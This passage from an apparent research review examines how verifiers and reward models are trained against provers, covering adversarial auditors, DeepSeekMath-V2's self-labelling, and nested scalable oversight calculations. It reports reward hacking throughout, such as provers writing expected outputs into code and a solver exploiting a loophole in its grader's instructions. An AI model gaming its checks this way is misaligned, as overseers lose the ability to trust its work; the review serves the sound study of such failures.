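Some methods update the verifier while the prover is still training. *Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (2025) trains a smaller model to judge the prover's reasoning and keeps updating it so that its rewards fit the prover's current behaviour. In *Cooper* (Hong, Yan and colleagues, 2025), the reward model is updated after every batch of the prover's work. It learns from correct solutions picked out by a simple program and from versions of them that another language model has rewritten to be wrong. Hong and colleagues report less exploitation than with a fixed reward model, but the prover's average accuracy rose by only 0.54%.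 Because another model writes the wrong examples, they may not resemble the errors that the prover is getting past the verifier.

Updating more often isn't always better. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, trained an attacker against a fixed reward model together with an "auditor", a small network that learns to recognise the attacker's answers from the reward model's internal activity. They then used the auditor to reduce the reward for suspicious answers while training an ordinary prover. One test measured how often that prover cheated on programming tasks, for instance by writing the expected outputs into its code. The result depended on how many times the attacker had trained for each update to the auditor:

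| Attacker updates per auditor update | Cheating rate of the final prover |
|---|---|
| 3 | 24.1% |
| 5 | 18.4% |
| 7 | 19.2% |
| 10 | 22.2% |

If the auditor learns too quickly, the attacker gets little useful feedback and finds fewer weaknesses for the auditor to learn from, but an auditor that learns too slowly misses new attacks. The best retraining interval probably differs for other tasks and models, but the experiment suggests that the attacker needs some time to succeed before the auditor trains again.

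Beigi and colleagues also tried retraining the reward model on the attacker's answers. The final prover cheated 32.3% of the time, compared with 56.9% without a defence and 18.4% with the auditor. They call retraining a one-time fix that the prover can eventually get around. But the auditor also stayed fixed while the final prover trained, so frequent updates at that stage cannot explain its advantage. The difference could come from the auditor's access to the reward model's internal activity, or from the many cycles it had already trained through against the attacker.

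*No Free Checker* proposes a test that a developer could use to decide when to retrain the verifier. The developer gives work that the training verifier accepted to a panel of verifiers that the prover has never trained against, and records the share the panel rejects. If this share rises, the prover is probably learning to satisfy the training verifier instead of doing better work. A test on a fixed set of old answers could miss the change, although *Checking the Checkers* notes that nobody has measured this directly during reinforcement learning.

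### Do old weaknesses return?

A verifier that trains only on the latest attacks might forget earlier ones, which the prover could then reuse. Most of these methods therefore keep old examples in the training data. Kirchner and colleagues give every earlier round an equal share, while Kim and Lee double the weight with each new round, so after three rounds the newest examples make up 57% of their data and the oldest 14%.

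The evidence that forgetting does harm is indirect. Wolf and colleagues got the best results when they kept all the old comparisons, but this also gave the reward model more data. When they mixed old and new comparisons without increasing the total, the results were only slightly better than with the newest comparisons alone. In their experiment, the amount of data apparently mattered more than keeping examples from every round.

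Beigi and colleagues found a larger effect. Their auditor kept a store of earlier attacks that it still had trouble recognising. When the store could hold 250 examples, the final prover cheated on 25.0% of programming tasks. Raising the capacity to 1,000 reduced this to 18.4%, and doubling it to 2,000 made almost no difference. A direct test of forgetting would be to retrain a verifier on new attacks alone and then try the old ones again.

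The prover can also keep bad habits after the verifier improves. When Wolf and colleagues continued training the prover from the previous round, it could not recover once it had learned to exploit an earlier reward model. Restarting it from its original weights worked best, although this discards any useful skills it had gained.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* that some habits persisted within a single training run despite penalties. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to reply to counselling patients and, in a separate run, to write stories. When trained with the reward model alone, it came to start about 60% of its counselling replies with "Okay" and to use the word "galactic" in almost all its stories. In their method, a large language model looked for such patterns every five steps and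 wrote penalties for them. Rare habits disappeared within a few steps, but the most common ones survived at low rates until the end, so their penalties had to stay in place.

Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model on the habits they had discovered, but the prover still learned to exploit it. The penalties for those habits did improve the final results on separate tests, from 3.37 to 3.80 in counselling and from 54.8 to 60.5 in creative writing. But the penalties came from a large, capable model, so the improvement does not show that a weak verifier could have found the habits itself.

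### Attacks the verifier has not seen

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) provide the clearest test of new attacks on reward models in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*. They took answers that a reward model had correctly ranked below better ones and edited them step by step until the order reversed or they reached 512 steps. One attack made simple changes such as swapping letters or repeating words. Another used the reward model's internal calculations to choose which words to replace. A third used a separate language model to suggest replacements that read naturally.

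The researchers then trained a reward model on several kinds of altered text, including examples of the first two attacks but not the third.

| Attack | In training? | Success before training | Success after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple edits | yes | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Edits guided by the reward model | yes | 95.3% | 64.7% |
| Natural-sounding replacements | no | 99.3% | 97.0% |

The unseen attack still worked almost every time, but it needed 83 steps on average instead of 49. The increase helps against a prover with a small budget. If the researchers had stopped each attack after 60 steps, the improvement would have looked much larger. Tamber and colleagues warn that weak attacks can make a model seem far more robust than it is.

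Training on one attack helped more against similar attacks. Training on simple edits alone reduced the success rate of guided edits from 95.3% to 88.0%. It helped much less against inserted sentences. When an unrelated sentence was inserted into a good answer, the reward model raised the answer's score 2.3% of the time before training and 1.8% after. Training on inserted sentences cut that rate to 0.03%.

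Beigi and colleagues also found that training an auditor to detect one exploit helped mainly with similar ones. Auditors trained to detect either flattery or needlessly long answers were good at detecting the other, but neither was much better than chance at detecting cheating in programming. In Kirchner and colleagues' variant, the verifiers trained against provers that sought only a high score, and they became more resistant to the other two attacks in only some rounds.

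Partial robustness can still help in ordinary training, where the prover does not search as hard as a dedicated attacker. Tamber and colleagues trained chatbots with the original and the improved reward models and had another model compare their answers. Chatbots trained with the improved reward models won about 46% of the comparisons, lost 39–43%, and tied the rest.

### Finding enough wrong work to learn from

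Retraining requires someone or something to identify the wrong work that the verifier accepted. Kirchner and colleagues and Hong and colleagues used answer keys, and Wolf and colleagues used a much larger model as the judge. Without such help, the verifier would be trained on its own mistaken verdicts. Trusted labels are expensive, and some developers have tried to automate the labelling, as DeepSeek did for DeepSeekMath-V2.

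An attacker can greatly reduce the number of labels needed. If 1% of a prover's accepted answers exploit a weakness, finding 1,000 examples by random checks would take about 100,000 trusted labels. An attacker that succeeds 80% of the time would produce 1,000 examples in about 1,250 answers. A developer can also find weaknesses before the real prover does by giving the attacker a larger training budget than the prover will have.

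Bukharin and colleagues treated an answer as bad if a second reward model gave it a very low score, so they needed no human labels. This method misses any bad answer that both reward models score highly, so retraining cannot correct the errors they share. Adding more than about 1,000 examples also made the final chatbot worse, perhaps because the attacker's answers were too similar.

### Will the protection hold against a stronger prover?

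In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, each verifier was tested against provers of the same size as those it trained against. The results therefore show how large a gap between prover and verifier a verifier can handle when it trains against the prover it will face, but not whether it would also resist being fooled by a prover with ten times the compute of the one it trained against.

The results on unseen attacks give reason to doubt that the protection would hold against a stronger prover, which may produce kinds of errors that its predecessor could not. Retraining on the new prover's work might restore the protection, but only if the overseer can still recognise enough of its errors. An answer key makes this easy in grade-school mathematics, but there is no answer key for problems that only the new prover can solve.

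A direct test would freeze a retrained verifier and train attackers of several sizes against it, each for the same number of steps. It would compare the share of wrong work this verifier accepts with the share accepted by a verifier never trained against attackers, at the same fixed false rejection rate. If the gap stayed the same as the attackers grew, retraining would have raised the tolerable ratio. If the gap shrank towards zero, retraining would have fixed only the weaknesses that the smaller prover could find.

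## What happens when the methods are combined or verifiers are upgraded in steps?

Retraining a verifier on the errors it missed is easy with an answer key, but proofs don't have one, and an expert can take more than an hour to grade a proof by hand. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that writes mathematical proofs and checks them itself. The company DeepSeek avoided much of the hand grading by combining two methods: it ran many checks on each new proof and retrained the verifier on the combined verdicts.

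### Training the first verifier

Shao and colleagues collected 17,503 problems, mainly from olympiads and similar contests, and had a language model attempt them. Mathematicians then scored a sample of the attempts. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a fatally flawed one got 0. The verifier learned by reinforcement learning to write an analysis of each proof and end it with a score. If the analysis had the required format, its reward was:

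1 − |predicted score − expert score|

A verifier can earn this reward in full by giving a flawed proof the right score, even if the flaw it describes doesn't exist. Shao and colleagues therefore had experts also grade the verifier's analyses, and used those grades to train a meta-verifier, a model that judges whether the reported flaws are real and justify the score. They then multiplied the verifier's reward by the meta-verifier's grade.

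On proofs held back from training, the meta-verifier's average quality grade for the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the verifier's predicted scores were no more accurate than before. The meta-verifier also supplied the training reward, so part of the rise may only mean that the verifier learned what the meta-verifier accepts.

Verifiers often reach the right verdict for the wrong reasons. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had 11 models judge 888 proofs of university-level mathematics. The average share of flawed proofs rejected fell by 12.3 percentage points when a rejection counted only if the model also gave a sound reason for it.

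### Labelling new proofs without people

The proof generator, which is the prover in this system, trains to write proofs that the verifier scores highly. As it improves, its errors become harder to find, and the verifier needs new examples to learn from. Shao and colleagues produce the labels as follows:

1. The verifier writes n separate analyses of a new proof.
2. Whenever an analysis reports a flaw, the system runs m meta-verifications. The report stands if a majority of them confirm it.
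3. If at least k of the analyses with the lowest score stand, the proof gets that score. If no reported flaw stands, the proof gets a 1. In any other case the system discards the proof or sends it to an expert.

In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely. Shao and colleagues say that the labels agreed well with experts' judgements in quality checks.

An example with invented numbers shows what the second step contributes. Suppose the verifier reads each proof 32 times and reports a nonexistent flaw in 5% of readings. At least one reading would then raise a false alarm about 81% of correct proofs. Now suppose meta-verification confirms 10% of false reports and 90% of true ones, and that two confirmed reports are enough to label a proof as flawed. If the readings are independent, the labels come out like this:

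| Proof | Label: flawed | Discarded or sent to an expert | Label: correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1% | 14% | 85% |
| Has an error that 10% of readings find | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| Has an error that no reading finds | 1% | 14% | 85% |

If the verifier finds an error only one time in ten, the procedure can still turn that error into a training example, and a later verifier may then find it in a single reading. But a proof with an error the verifier never finds gets the same label as a correct proof. If 500 of 1,000 new proofs are correct, 400 contain an error the verifier rarely finds and 100 contain one it never finds, then about 20% of the proofs labelled correct are wrong, and most of those contain an error it never finds. Retraining on these labels teaches the verifier to accept such errors.

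### Sixty-four passed checks

The generator also learns to assess its own proofs. Its reward is weighted 76% on the proof and 24% on the accuracy of its self-assessment. Without this training, a generator asked to write and assess a proof in one response tended to call the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

For the hardest problems, the trained generator starts with 64 proofs and checks each one 64 times. It rewrites the best proofs to address the reported flaws, checks the new versions, and repeats this for up to 16 rounds. It stops early if a proof passes all 64 checks.

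Human experts graded the highest-scoring proofs. The system solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, and four of the six from the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, with partial credit on another. Both results were at gold-medal level. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human participant scored 90. Every problem it fully solved had a proof that passed all 64 checks.

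The 64-check rule applies the reject-if-any rule to 64 checks. If the checks are independent, an error that a single check misses 80% of the time survives all 64 less than once in a million times, while an error that a single check misses 99% of the time survives 53% of the time. The rule therefore removes nearly all errors except those the verifier almost never catches. The three competitions are too small a sample to show how common those errors are. Even if the 20 fully solved problems were the only ones whose proofs passed all 64 checks, meaning no passing proof had an error, the 95% upper limit on the error rate of passing proofs would be about 14%.

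Some of the other results are weaker evidence because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs. On 91 in-house problems, for example, it scored DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs above those of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepSeekMath-V2 had an advantage because its generator was trained to satisfy this verifier.

### When prover and verifier share their weights

In each round of training, the generator starts from the verifier's weights. From the second round on, the verifier starts from a model trained to both write and check proofs, and in the final search a single model does both. The prover and verifier therefore stay about equally capable. The generator trains on the verifier's scores, so the verifier faces an adaptive prover, but the results don't show that a weak verifier stays reliable against a much stronger prover.

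Shared weights also make shared blind spots more likely. Models seem to be lenient towards their own errors in proofs, as *Verification Mirage* found with medical images. *QED* (2026), which describes a system for research-level problems, reports that using one model as both prover and verifier let through more flawed proofs, even in separate conversations, so the system's developers made the verification stage more independent. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), a grader built on OpenAI's o3 model misgraded 28.9% of o3's own proofs and at most 23.3% of those by other models.

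Revising a proof until the verifier accepts it can make this worse. *Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) cites a test of an earlier system on 30 olympiad-style problems. For 28 of them, the system produced a solution that its own grader gave full marks five times in a row, but most of these solutions were completely wrong. Dang and colleagues found that the solver was exploiting a loophole in the grader's instructions. It had not been trained to do so, but repeated revision in response to the grader's comments was enough to produce the behavior.

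A developer who watches only the verifier's scores would not notice such a failure. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju, 2026) measured how far a verifier's estimate can be from the true error rate. A model with 7 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, and GPT-4o-mini either accepted each answer or passed the problem to a stronger model. The small model then trained on the stronger model's corrections. The verifier's estimate of the share of final answers that were wrong stayed at about 3%, but the true share ranged from 14% to 32% because the training made the small model worse and the verifier did not detect this. This was a single training run, but the gap is much too large to be an accident of one run.

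Rajput and colleagues also simulated a simple classifier that did improve with training. Without training, 33% of the final answers were wrong. Training on corrections to rejected answers reduced this to 25%. When training also used accepted answers as examples of correct work, as DeepSeek's labelling does, the rate fell only to 30%. Wrong answers mislabelled as correct removed more than half of the improvement.

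Keeping some human grading is a safeguard that takes relatively little work. *ProofVerifier* (2026) labelled 20,900 examples by agreement among several models and had people audit samples from different parts of the data. This took less than a twelfth of the human work needed to grade every example. The audits can reveal errors that all the models share, provided the graders can recognise them.

### Adding one method at a time

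Kong and colleagues built a verifier from many of the same parts as DeepSeek's and measured the effect of each addition. They started with Intern-S2-Preview, a 35-billion-parameter model, and tested every version on 94 proofs it had not trained on.

| Version of the verifier | False acceptance rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 48.4% | 23.9% |
| Trained on experts' verdicts | 32.7% | 34.5% |
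| Reward also depends on the explanation | 27.9% | 33.9% |
| More expert labels for difficult proofs | 20.2% | 43.2% |
| More correct proofs in the training data | 23.0% | 18.6% |
| Eight checks, reject-if-any | 15.0% | 20.6% |
| GPT-5.5, for comparison | 20.0% | 36.8% |

Extra labels on difficult proofs mostly made the verifier stricter, because most of those proofs were flawed. Kong and colleagues corrected this by repairing flawed proofs and adding about 1,200 of them as correct examples, which more than halved false rejections. The eight checks then removed about a third of the remaining false acceptances while adding few false rejections, because repeated checks again tended to reject the same correct proofs.

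From the first row to the last version, the drop in false acceptances is equivalent to about 290 Elo points by the formula used earlier, and false rejections fell too. These gains were measured on a fixed set of proofs. Each part's contribution also depends on the order in which Kong and colleagues added the parts. For instance, eight checks might have helped the original model more, or made it reject too many proofs.

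The comparison with GPT-5.5 is encouraging for weak verifiers. The original 35-billion-parameter model scored 27.0 out of 100 at proving undergraduate problems and GPT-5.5 scored 64.5, yet the weaker model was the better judge of proofs after training on experts' labels. However, Kong and colleagues did not train a prover against their verifier, and the test proofs may answer problems that appeared in its training data. DeepSeekMath-V2 provides no evidence that a weak verifier can judge a stronger prover, because its prover and verifier are equally strong.

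Barkallah and colleagues found that their method got worse when they removed the comparison between the rewritten proof and the original, the separate check of each module, or the final review of reported errors. The versions without the comparison or the module checks still beat a direct reading, so some of the benefit comes from the rewriting itself.

### Comparisons at equal cost

A combined system usually uses more computation than its parts, which could explain its advantage. Dang and colleagues controlled for this in tests of a system that picks out the unproved claims a proof depends on when its solver gets stuck. The system gives each claim and its negation to fresh copies of the model, without the proof. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full system scored 55% on 30 difficult olympiad-style problems. Without this step, it scored 34.3%, even with up to 2.1 million tokens per problem, as many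 as the full system used on its hardest problem. The scores measure the quality of the final proofs, so they don't show how much of the gain came from better checking and how much from useful lemmas.

Their results also show that a less accurate grader can work better in a full system. One version of their grader matched human grades 49.8% of the time and another only 28.1%, but the second worked better in the system because it accepted fewer bad proofs (17.2% against 26.9%). When it wrongly rejected a proof, the solver simply tried again.

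*V1* (2026) compared two ways of training a model of about 4 billion parameters to check its own programs. One version learned from solutions the model was writing at that point in training, and the other from solutions it had written before training began. With equal computation at test time, the version trained on current solutions did better on every benchmark. This supports retraining on fresh solutions, though the prover and verifier were again equally strong.

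*SLMJury* (2026), which tested small models as judges, found little benefit from panels and none from debate. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time and the best panel of three 89.61%. Every form of debate among judges scored 0.69 to 3.29 points below its strongest member working alone. The top judges made most of their mistakes on the same items, so combining them corrected few errors.

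Rajput and colleagues compared a panel of verifiers with random audits in their simulation. Four verifiers with independent blind spots, any of which could reject an answer, reduced the share of wrong final answers from 25% to 14%, but needed four verifier calls per answer. Auditing 40% of answers against the truth and training on the results reduced it only to 22%, since most audits checked answers that the verifier already judged well. The panel's advantage depends on its verifiers having independent blind spots, which real models seldom have.

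An alternative to combining methods is to use a better verifier. When Rajput and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 on hard mathematics problems, the verifier accepted about 5% of wrong answers instead of 42%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of all answers although only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

### Passing trust up a chain

A developer without a stronger trusted verifier could try to create one in steps. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one. If the oversight succeeds, the stronger model becomes the verifier for the next model, and so on up to the target model. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight and use their Elo model to calculate when this works.

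In one of their examples, both slopes equal 1, so 100 points of general ability add 100 points of skill at the oversight game for either side. The target prover is 500 points above the first verifier in general ability and 300 points ahead of it in the game. A prover with the same general ability as the verifier would therefore be 200 points behind in the game. If the chain has n equal steps, each prover is 500/n points above its verifier in general ability, and its lead in the game is 500/n − 200. Every step has to succeed, so the chance of overall success is:

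P(n) = [1 / (1 + 10^((500/n − 200)/400))]ⁿ

| Steps | Prover's lead at each step | Chance that one step succeeds | Chance that all succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| 2 | 50 | 42.9% | 18.4% |
| 3 | −33 | 54.8% | 16.4% |
| 10 | −150 | 70.3% | 3.0% |

Shorter steps make each contest easier for the verifier, but its lead can never exceed the 200 points it has over an equally capable prover, and with that lead it wins only 76% of the time. The verifier has to win at every step, so the chance that the whole chain succeeds falls towards zero as the chain gets longer.

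The chain helps more when the verifier has a large lead over an equally able prover. With a lead of 800 points instead of 200, one step succeeds about 85% of the time and three steps about 93%. As the lead grows, the best number of steps approaches one for every 174 points of general ability (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10). With no lead, a single step is best.

The same formula gives an estimate of how much the other methods might improve nested oversight. If a method adds 100 points to the verifier's skill at every step, the best success rate in the example rises from 18% to 33%. Two such methods would raise it to about 50% if their gains added together, but they may not. For example, a critic and a longer check that find the same errors help little more together than either does alone.

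### Success rates in the four games

Engels and colleagues applied the calculation to the curves they had fitted for their oversight games, choosing the best number of steps for each. When the target prover was 400 points above the first verifier in general ability, the estimated success rates were:

| Game | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
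| Wargames | 9.4% |

Even the best rate is poor, since a judge who picked a side at random would win half of all single debates. The rates fall further for larger gaps. More steps help as the gap grows in Debate, Mafia and Wargames, where the verifier's slope is steeper than the prover's. In Backdoor Code, two steps are best only over a middle range of gaps, and a single step is best for gaps above that range.

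These estimates rely on curves fitted to data from untrained provers and a narrow range of ability, and they assume that neither side's skill levels off. The experiments covered only single contests, and no model that passed one went on to oversee a stronger model. Winning a game of Mafia also does not show that a model can be trusted as a verifier.

Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. If two steps each succeed 42.9% of the time, the chance that both succeed could be anywhere from zero to 42.9%, depending on how their outcomes are related. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that dependence could make errors either build up or partly cancel. DeepSeek's labelling shows one way errors could build up. If one round's verifier cannot detect an error in a proof, the proof enters the training data labelled as correct, and the next round's verifier learns to accept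 the error.
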